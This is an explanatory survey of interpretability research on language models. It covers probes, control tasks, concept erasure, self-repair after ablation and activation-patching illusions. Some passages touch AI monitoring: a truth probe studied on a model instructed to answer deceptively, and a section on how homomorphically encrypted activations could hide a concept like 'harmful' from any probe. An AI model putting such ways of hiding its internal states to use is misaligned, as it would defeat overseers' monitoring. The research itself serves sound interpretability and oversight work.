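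Erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69. An older erasure method, which also makes the class means equal but removes more of the activation, raised it to 3.24. A researcher using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information at any one of the first seven layers had only a mild effect. This is consistent with the idea that later layers can recover the information, but BERT is a different kind of model, and its early layers may have mattered less for the task.

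### Robust readings of an unknown copy

Redundancy makes reading a concept more reliable because errors that the copies don't share partly cancel, as in the rise from 69 to 98 percent with 16 units. If half of each unit's noise variance were common to all 16, reading all of them would give 75 percent instead of 98. Adding more units would hardly help, because the shared noise doesn't average out.

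Redundancy also makes it unclear which copy a probe has found. If two units hold exact copies, (c, c), then the probes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) give identical scores on every input. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights favors (½, ½), because its penalty is half as large as for the other two. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for all three. The probe's weights therefore depend on the fitting method and don't show which copy the network itself uses.

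The choice of probe matters when the copies differ. If a new kind of input produces (1, −1), the three probes output 1, −1 and 0, meaning that the concept is present, absent and inconclusive, respectively. No test on the original inputs could have distinguished the probes.

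## Information that is present and information that is used

When two units carry the same concept, later layers may read both units or only one. A concept is decodable at some place in a network if a reader can recover it from the activations there. The network uses the concept at that place if the network's output depends on the concept's representation there. A probe's accuracy measures only decodability.

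### A probe that relies on an unused unit

For example, a network with fixed weights might have two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, that both equal 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, on every training example. The later layers use only h₁, and the output equals h₁. A researcher's probe might give both units a weight of 0.5.

| Activation | Output | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
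| (1, −3) | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, 3) | −1 | 1 |

At (1, −3), the network behaves exactly as it did at (1, 1), but the probe classifies the concept as absent. At (−1, 3), the network's output flips, but the probe still classifies the concept as present. On inputs like the training examples, the probe's AUC is 1.

With fixed weights, then, activity is free to change only in directions to which the later layers are insensitive, and a reader is exposed to such changes to the extent that it relies on those directions. For a linear readout r of length one, this can be made exact. Split the probe's weights into a part along r and a remainder u perpendicular to it:

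w = a·r + u

A change δ perpendicular to r doesn't affect the output, but it moves the probe's score by w·δ = u·δ, where u is the part of w perpendicular to r. In the example, r is (1, 0) and u is (0, 0.5), so the change from (1, 1) to (1, −3), which is (0, −4), moves the score by −2. A probe with weights (0.9, 0.1) would still give a positive score, 0.6, at (1, −3), and the second unit would have to fall below −9 to make the score negative. Changes perpendicular to r don't affect the score of a probe with weights (1, 0).

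Real networks are more complicated. Later layers are non-linear, so the directions that affect their output depend on the current activation. For example, a small change to a ReLU unit's negative input doesn't change its output. In a transformer, many later layers read the residual stream, and a direction is free only if it affects none of them. The probe's sensitivity to the second unit causes errors only if some input moves that unit alone, as in the move to (1, −3).

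### Decodable by which reader

Whether a concept is decodable also depends on the reader. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, build on a measure that makes this explicit. For a concept Y, an activation Z and a family V of permitted readers, the usable information is

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

where the first term is the lowest average loss that a reader in V can achieve without seeing the activation, and the second is the lowest it can achieve with it.

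Suppose a concept is present when two units, h₁ and h₂, have the same sign, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If all four cases are equally common, guessing without the activations gives a loss of one bit. Both classes average (0, 0), so no linear probe does better, and the linearly usable information is 0 bits. A probe with two ReLU units can compute |h₁ + h₂|, which is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, so it can use the full bit.

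Later layers can extract information more flexibly than a linear probe, so a network can use a concept that every linear probe misses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what affected the answer in vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens covering the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes recovered the count accurately from those tokens, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

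Neuroscientists encountered the same problem earlier. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding that researchers can decode from broad parts of the human visual system the category of an object a person sees, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise it.

### Control tasks

Early work on this problem addressed a slightly different question, whether a good score reflects the activations or the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, paired each real task with a control task that a probe can only solve by memorising. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so that "table", for example, had the same tag in every sentence. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy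 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On activations from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly and scored 71.2 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer did about equally well on the real task (97.3 percent) but scored 92.8 percent on the control, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With the linear probe, ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6 percent versus 97.2 percent) but higher selectivity (31.4 versus 26.0).

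*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are too unlike language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best model for the task simply memorises each word's tag. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still used a similar control. It trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

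A selective probe has found something in the activations. The network may still make no use of it, as with the second unit above.

### Removing a property and watching the output

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested directly whether BERT uses a grammatical property to predict words. They removed the property from the last layer with INLP, the method of repeated projection, and measured how well the model still predicted words. As one control, they removed the same number of random directions. As another, they gave the property back as an explicit label and retrained the output step, to see whether the drop in performance came from losing that property or from losing something removed along with it.

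Before removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly (the words were visible to it in this test).

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| syntactic dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
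| named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| end of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but unused. Probes identify them far more accurately than chance, yet removing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them in the last. However, when they hid the words to be predicted, which is closer to how BERT was trained, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

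Elazar and colleagues also report no correlation between probe accuracy and importance. They tested only six properties, so they could have missed quite a strong relationship, and the phrase-boundary result is better evidence than the lack of correlation.

The large drops in the table are largely due to the removal method. For dependencies, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, leaving little to predict words from. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. In its run of INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three, which would leave no evidence that BERT uses those two.

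Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two methods that remove far fewer directions, between 12 and 45. Projecting out differences between class means lowered word accuracy to 79.5 percent for dependencies, 65.4 percent for fine parts of speech and 86.9 percent for coarse ones. LEACE lowered it to 86.8, 71.0 and 90.2 percent. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 93.7 percent or higher. So BERT uses all three properties in its last layer, but removing dependencies lowers accuracy by only 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment. They could not get the data for phrase boundaries, so that result has not been checked in the same way.

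### Probe weights and the features behind an answer

Later studies have looked for the same gap in larger language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decoded which category a term belongs to in all four models it tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions it found often had only weak control over the words the model predicted.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features that a truth probe weights most heavily with those that most affect the model's answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether a statement is true, and decomposed its activations with an SAE of 16,384 latents. They ranked the latents first by alignment with the probe, |w·d|, where w is the probe's direction and d is the latent's decoder direction, and then by how steeply the balance between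 the answers "True" and "False" changes with the latent's activity. The top 200 latents in the two rankings had 22 in common, where chance would give between two and three.

They then ablated 16 latents at a time. Ablating latents that were high in both rankings flipped 13 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for latents high only in the probe's ranking and 1 percent for random latents. The probe's own score moved far more when they ablated the probe-only latents. On held-out statements, with larger sets of latents, the gap between the shared and probe-only latents was narrower, at 12.2 percent against 8.5 percent.

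Part of the gap comes from how the latents were ranked, not from the probe. A latent adds f·(w·d) to the probe's score, where f is its activity, so a latent that rarely fires contributes almost nothing, however well its direction d aligns with the probe's weights w. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 latents by their actual contribution, ablating them flipped 17.6 percent of answers, more than ablating the 16 latents shared by both rankings. The experiment shows that a probe's weights alone aren't enough to identify which features matter to the model, but it doesn't show that the probe mostly reads things the model ignores.

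### Features that feed only the probe or only the output

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, a 2026 circuit-tracing study by Palit, Draye and colleagues, separates the two more thoroughly. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses a small number of active features to reconstruct what the feed-forward layers add to the residual stream. Because the reconstruction is a sum, researchers can trace how much each feature contributes to any value computed later in the model. Earlier work of this kind traced contributions to the next token's score, and Palit and colleagues also traced them to the score of a difference-of-means probe.

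For each prompt, this gives two sets of features, one for the probe and one for the next token. Palit and colleagues ablated the features only in the probe set, then those only in the next-token set, then those in both. They did this for four concepts, with 50 prompts each, in two small open models. Each cell in the table gives the average probe score after the ablation and the share of prompts on which the most likely next token changed.

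| Model and concept | Score before | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.52 | 41.28; 0% | 101.82; 100% | 36.50; 38% |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 28.31 | −12.11; 0% | 28.70; 100% | 0.57; 30% |
| Gemma-2-2B, reasoning | −21.44 | −16.39; 0% | −20.91; 92% | −11.24; 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.87 | 29.84; 25% | 41.84; 100% | 2.93; 67% |
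| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10; 0% | 0.43; 100% | 0.67; 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40; 0% | −0.48; 100% | 0.45; 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39; 0% | 0.57; 100% | −0.33; 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11; 0% | 0.09; 100% | 0.08; 17% |

The separation is clearest for toxicity in Gemma. Removing the probe-only features lowers the probe's score by 60 percent but never changes the next token, which always changes when the output-only features are removed, with little effect on the score. In terms of the two-unit example, much of this probe's score depends on a second unit.

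Truthfulness in Gemma is the main exception. Removing the probe-only features changed the next token on a quarter of the prompts. Removing the shared features lowered the score by 93 percent and changed two thirds of the tokens, a larger effect than in any other row for Gemma. A truth probe on this model seems to read much of the information the model uses for its answer.

We can learn almost nothing from the truthfulness results for Llama. The probe was right 55 percent of the time, and only about 11 features contributed to the probe but not to the output. Removing those features did not change the score, and removing the output-only features changed it slightly.

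Some of the other rows are odd too. The reasoning probe in Gemma gave negative scores on every test prompt, so a rise towards zero counts as a weaker reading. For sentiment in Llama, removing the features did not simply erase the concept. The paper describes a similar move towards zero, but the score went from −0.47 to 2.40, about five times as far from zero on the other side.

In both models, between 40 and 64 percent of the features in the probe's set were also in the output's set, so Palit and colleagues go too far in concluding that representing a concept and producing the output rely on circuits that do not overlap. The zeros in the probe-only column are partly a product of the selection, because a feature gets into that column only if the tracing found that it had little effect on the next token. The selection did not guarantee how far the score would fall without those features, so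 the size of that drop is more informative.

The test also measures only effects on the next token. When a model reads an insult quoted in a harassment report, its representation of the toxicity may have no effect on the next token but still influence a judgement it gives two sentences later. A probe that reads such features can be useful for monitoring because it may detect something the model has represented but not yet acted on. However, those features could also change without visibly affecting the next token.

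### Why simple features dominate the activations

One concept can be much easier to find in a network than another, even when the network uses both equally. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to take 32 binary inputs and report two features of them, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both features perfectly, including on new inputs.

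The two features nevertheless explained very different shares of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations. Lampinen and colleagues measured each share by using linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one about 5 percent.

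One feature can have most of a layer's variance even when the network uses another feature just as much. Suppose a layer has two units and its activation is (3e, h), where the easy feature e and the hard feature h are each 1 or −1. The easy feature then has 90 percent of the variance. If the next layer multiplies the first unit by 1 and the second by 3, the two outputs are 3e and 3h, and the network relies on both features equally. An analyst who keeps only the direction of greatest variance will keep e and lose h. Flipping h also takes a smaller change in the activation than flipping e, 2 instead of 6.

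The trained networks behaved the same way. Adding or subtracting a difference vector for one feature flipped the network's output for that feature without affecting its output for the other, and flipping the hard feature took a smaller change. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one, which needed at least four components.

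The bias toward simple features also distorted comparisons between networks. Two networks that each computed hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple ones. *Representation biases* raises two possible explanations for some of the convergence between models. Real constraints may limit what networks learn, but the models may also agree mainly on the simplest features, because those dominate the measurements.

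Two causes account for most of the bias. The first is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more variance. Training a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one narrowed the gap between them. The second is that a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. It can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and each way leaves different intermediate results in the activations. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its inputs, the gap disappeared.

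The bias is common but has exceptions. It also appeared in transformers, where features that came earlier in the output accounted for more variance, and rare features accounted for less than common ones. In one set of experiments, however, image networks with residual connections favoured shape over colour, although colour was easier to learn. In the small networks, combining dropout with the Adam optimiser could slightly reverse the bias by the end of training.

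This problem affects supervised probes less than methods that look for features without labels, because labels for h would lead a probe to the second unit however little that unit varies. An SAE that drops e from the example makes a squared error of 9 on every input, while one that drops h makes an error of only 1. Lampinen and colleagues expect SAEs to neglect low-variance features for this reason, though their experiments on lost features used principal components. Causal tests help only to a limited extent, because researchers usually choose which features to intervene on from those that these methods have already found.

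### Computing on encrypted activations

*Representation biases* also describes an extreme case, in which a system uses information that no practical reader could find. Homomorphic encryption is a family of codes that allow a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. *nGraph-HE* (2018) defines the property with an encryption function E and a decryption function D. For a computation f, there is another computation g on encrypted data such that

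f(x) = D(g(E(x)))

A toy version of one scheme, far too small to be secure, encrypts single bits. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit m, choose a small random number r and another random number q, and compute

c = m + 2r + 101q

Someone with the key decrypts c by dividing it by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). The bit 1 becomes 712 when r = 2 and q = 7, and 411 when r = 3 and q = 4. The bit 0 becomes 917 when r = 4 and q = 9. Without the key, there is no obvious sign that 712 and 411 encrypt the same bit.

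Multiplying two encrypted bits encrypts whether both are 1. For example, 712 and 411 each encrypt a 1, and their product, 292,632, leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by the secret key, 101. The remainder is odd, so the result correctly decrypts to 1. Adding two encrypted bits encrypts whether exactly one is 1. Here the sum is 1,123, which leaves an even remainder of 12 and so decrypts to 0. These two operations are enough to build any logical computation, and whoever performs it never sees the unencrypted bits.

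*A review of homomorphic encryption and software tools* (2015) explains that repeated encryptions of the same message look unrelated in a secure encryption scheme. If a network's activations were encrypted this way, the concept "harmful" could determine the output without leaving a pattern that a probe could learn. The usable information about the concept would be zero for any practical reader without the key and complete for a reader with it. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a system can compute with features without representing them in any straightforward format.

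The usual reply is that such codes need too many resources for training to produce them. The toy scheme shows why they need so many. Multiplying the earlier product by 712 again should give a number that still decrypts to 1, but the remainders multiply to 35 × 5 = 175. Dividing 175 by 101 leaves 74, which is even, so decryption gives 0. Longer computations therefore need much larger numbers or a step that refreshes the code.

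Kun (2026), in *updates on heir homomorphic encryption*, gives current figures from work on a Google compiler for encrypted programs. A small network for detecting card fraud took about 2 seconds per input on encrypted data and 0.5 milliseconds on ordinary data, a 4,000-fold slowdown. Using a graphics processor reduced the slowdown for a recommendation model to about 50-fold. Encrypted language models still take seconds per token, even on hardware such as eight graphics processors, and need hundreds of gigabytes of key material.

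Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce full encryption. It rewards a network for predicting well, not for hiding anything, and a network that used nearly all of its fixed capacity for encryption would predict far worse than an unencrypted network of the same size. An encrypted language model would still have to produce readable text, so its weights would have to contain the decryption step, and a researcher could look for it there.

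The argument about how much computation a code requires does not apply to codes that require less. If a network stores a concept in whether two units have the same sign, no linear probe can detect it, but the next layer can read it with only two ReLU units. A probe with a hidden layer would also detect it, but such probes also scored 92.8 percent on random tags, so a researcher would need a control task to show that the probe had not simply learned the concept during its own training.

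## What removing or replacing activations can show

A probe can read information that the network never uses, so researchers usually test for use by removing or replacing part of an activation and seeing whether the output changes.

The effects of removing or replacing activations can be misleading. Ablating a component can have little effect even when the component matters, because later layers partly compensate for the loss. A replacement can also produce the expected effect through a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

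### Direct effects, total effects and self-repair

A logit is the raw score that a language model gives to a possible next token. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can split the correct token's logit into a contribution from each component, as long as one holds the final normalisation fixed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish two effects of changing a component's output:

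- direct effect: the change in the logit if all other components keep their old outputs
- total effect: the change in the logit if later components respond

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair as the total effect of an ablation minus its direct effect. Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating the head would lower the logit by 0.5 if nothing else changed, but the logit falls by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Someone who looked only at the ablation would estimate the head's contribution at 0.2, less than half of what it adds directly.

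The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them had large total effects because later layers depend on their output.

Researchers first noticed self-repair in 2022, while studying how the language model GPT-2 Small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated these, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name. The researchers called these backup heads and suspected that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts.

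McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout as a necessary cause by finding the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a model trained without it. Using 1,209 prompts about facts, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. After they ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred token, lowered it less after an ablation. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

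These two responses could come from different mechanisms. A real backup does nothing while the first component works and takes over when it fails. An erasing component always subtracts a share of what the first one writes. If the first component adds 1 to the logit and the second subtracts 70 percent of that, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The formula above would count the other 0.7 as repair, even though no component has taken over.

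### Partial, noisy and partly due to normalisation

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary training text rather than one narrow task. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

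Some of it needs no later component to respond at all. The final normalisation divides the activation by its length, and removing a head usually makes the activation shorter. Everything that remains then counts for more. If S is the length before the ablation and S′ the length after it, and no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

If the old logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2 percent difference in length reduces the drop from 0.5 to 0.31.

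Averaged across many layers, normalisation offset around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure a rough estimate, and elsewhere they describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example with the 0.5 head, 30 percent of the direct effect would be 0.15, or half of the repair, while 30 percent of the repair would be 0.09.

Individual neurons in the feed-forward layers accounted for much of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Many of these neurons normally erased part of the head's effect, and erased less of it after the ablation. Which neurons did the repair also varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers of a given head on more than 16 percent of the tokens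 examined.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation. They tentatively suggest that part of it occurs because many heads can perform the same task, and the first to perform it signals to the others that the task is done. GPT-2 Small's backup heads fit this account, since they start copying names when given the activation that the name movers normally receive. But self-repair doesn't seem to occur for heads with some very basic functions, such as attending to the previous token.

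### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. On their account, the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated component, and the ablation merely releases them.

They asked four open models, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge statements true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it claimed. In each model they identified one or two neurons (the core) that carried 53 to 57 percent of the model's total effect on the verdict. They then set the core to various values and measured how later components responded.

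Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement in question and a′ its activation on the partner. With m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a, setting the neuron to a value v amounts to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the partner statement. The doses have the following effects on a neuron with an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one.

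| Neuron set to | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Setting this neuron to zero sends twice the usual signal for "false" when the statement is true and doubles the existing signal when it is false, even though it looks like removing the neuron. Replacing the activation with its average over many statements comes closer to a dose of 0, but it overshoots badly when the two statements in a pair have similar activations. In the data of Ahmad and colleagues, these doses reached a magnitude of 5.1. Replacing the activation with the value from a random statement gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on whether that statement is true or false. This could explain some of the unevenness in earlier results.

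The next step is to measure what a later component contributes at a given dose. Ahmad and colleagues keep the core at that dose and replace the later component's activation with the one it would have on the partner statement, where the core gets the mirror-image dose. The contribution E is how much this lowers the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, in logits. They propose that it follows a straight line:

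E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal about the answer, and γ is how strongly the core affects the component. A component with a positive γ is called a relay, and one with a negative γ is called a counterweight.

One neuron in Qwen has own = −1.79 and γ = −1.16. It therefore contributes −2.95 logits to the right answer in the intact model, where the dose is 1, and −1.79 logits at a dose of 0. An ablation study would count this 1.16-logit difference as repair, even though the way the neuron responds to the core has not changed.

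Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions (neurons and similar units) and count 68 as following the law, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variance depending on the model. The size of γ tended to be larger where a component's input weights lined up with what the core writes. This suggests that the coupling is a property of the network and not just of the experiment.

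They then returned to the name task in GPT-2 Small. Ten heads from the earlier work lie in layers that the name movers can influence. Seven of them followed the law, all as counterweights. The strongest, by a factor of seven, was a head already known to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. Of the other three, two barely responded, and one had a curved response that became almost straight when the researchers also controlled the suppressing head.

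### How much the dose account explains

The 68 directions were counted because their slopes were reliably different from zero, whether or not a straight line fitted well, so the count is limited evidence that the responses are linear. At the two doses kept out of the fit, interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave a quarter of the line's squared error (in units of measurement noise), and a quadratic curve gave less than a sixth. The responses are smooth, but many are slightly curved. The smoothness is evidence against an abrupt switch within the tested range, though a component that takes over gradually could produce similar responses.

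The claim that the compensating components were opposing the core all along also fits some of them better than others. It describes the Qwen neuron well, but a neuron in Mistral has own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, so the fitted line gives it a contribution of 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 at a dose of 0. This neuron counts as a counterweight, yet it contributes almost nothing until the core weakens and then helps, which is very close to what the earlier researchers meant by a backup. The dispute is partly about terminology, because the same behavior can also be described as two opposite influences that cancel in the intact model.

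Ahmad and colleagues report that normalisation explains at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked, compared with the earlier 30 percent, but the two figures come from different interventions. Removing a head tends to shorten the final activation, so normalisation amplifies what is left. Ahmad and colleagues instead replaced the core's activation with one from the opposite kind of statement, and at large doses with an even stronger signal. Replacement does not necessarily shorten the final activation and sometimes lengthened it, in which case normalisation weakened the other components.

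The figures are also shares of different quantities, so both can be right. The 30 percent compares the effect of normalisation on the whole logit with the direct effect of the removed head. The 4.5 percent compares normalisation's effect on one later component with the total change in that component's contribution, for the featured component in each of three models. Normalisation multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can't explain why some components switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not carry over to ablations that delete a component.

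The choice of components limits the result more. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, such as "true", "wrong" or "lie". They selected them before running any intervention, so they could not pick the ones that happened to respond. But this criterion excluded every component that affects the verdict without its weights promoting or suppressing such words, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for those. The results also don't rule out components that have no coupling to the core in the intact model and activate only after an ablation.

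The test on GPT-2 Small uses components that other people chose, but it covers only ten of them, and the result is a little fragile. If the measurements from the unaltered model are left out, two of the heads that the intervention can reach no longer qualify, and one head that it cannot reach now qualifies. The test also doesn't cover ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found self-repair to be very uneven.

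On either account, a small drop after an ablation is poor evidence that a component was unimportant. Rushing and Nanda point out that this is less of a problem when researchers only want to know which components belong to a mechanism. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom changes which ones researchers identify, though it can affect borderline cases.

### Patching along a direction the network ignores

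Researchers often want to replace only one concept in an activation and leave everything else alone. To do this along a direction v of length one, they take the activation h_B of the current input and give it the other input's reading on v:

patched activation = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing activations along v can change the output as though the concept had changed, even if the network doesn't represent the concept along v.

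One example is a small linear network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and their output weights are (0, 2, 1). The first unit carries x but has an output weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third unit passes x to the output.

We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit.

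1. The hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
2. Their readings on v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
3. Adding 4/√2 times v to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5.

The network now gives the output for 5, although the third unit still holds 1. The first unit supplied the information that distinguishes the inputs, and the second influenced the output. Patching either unit alone leaves the output at 1.

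This can happen in real transformers. In GPT-2 Small, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity don't affect what it writes. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to search for a direction that would change the model's answer on the name task. They found one in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing, and the direction appeared to encode the order of the names.

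A common method for editing facts in language models makes a small change to one weight matrix, and it works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to patching activations along one direction, so it too could succeed by activating an otherwise unused pathway.

They still think patching can be useful. They also found a direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream that they consider a real representation of name order, and traced how other heads write and use it. One of their checks is to remove the part of a direction that has no effect on the next weight matrix's output, then patch along the remainder. If the effect of patching mostly disappears, the direction is suspect.

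### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply this check to (0, 0, 1), the unit that actually passes x on. The ignored part of this direction is (0, −0.4, 0.8), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction fails the check because only 20 percent of its effect survives.

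This counterexample depends on the remainder being shorter than one, which weakens the patch. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remainder, and they expect this to make matters worse. In this example, rescaling removes the problem, because patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) after rescaling it to length one gives an output of exactly 5. However, the remainder of the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 points the same way, so it passes too. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as the real one. The check therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in a network with only one output. A real layer writes to hundreds of dimensions, which gives the check more information to use.

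Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the patches rarely changed the model's answer to the intended name. Patches to the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small did so in at most 4.2 percent of cases, while the unpatched model gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right. Wu and colleagues see success rates of around 85 percent in some of their own work and regard 4 percent as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on how much the patch narrowed the gap between the two names' logits. A narrower gap shows that the patch influences GPT-2, but it is weaker evidence that the model then behaves as if the names had been swapped.

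The two sides agree on the algebra but disagree about how to describe it. Wu and colleagues say that the three-unit network can be described as computing x − x + x, with two pathways that normally cancel, and that finding one of these pathways reveals something true about the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that cancelling pathways are possible but think it implausible that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components contains such a pair. For understanding how the network handles ordinary inputs, this disagreement matters less than the fact that no input can produce the activation (3, 2, 1), since the second unit is always zero unless it is altered directly.

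### Activations that no input produces

Interventions often create activations unlike those the model produces naturally. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural activations with ones altered by three common methods: adding a difference of means, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and patching along learned directions. For all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other.

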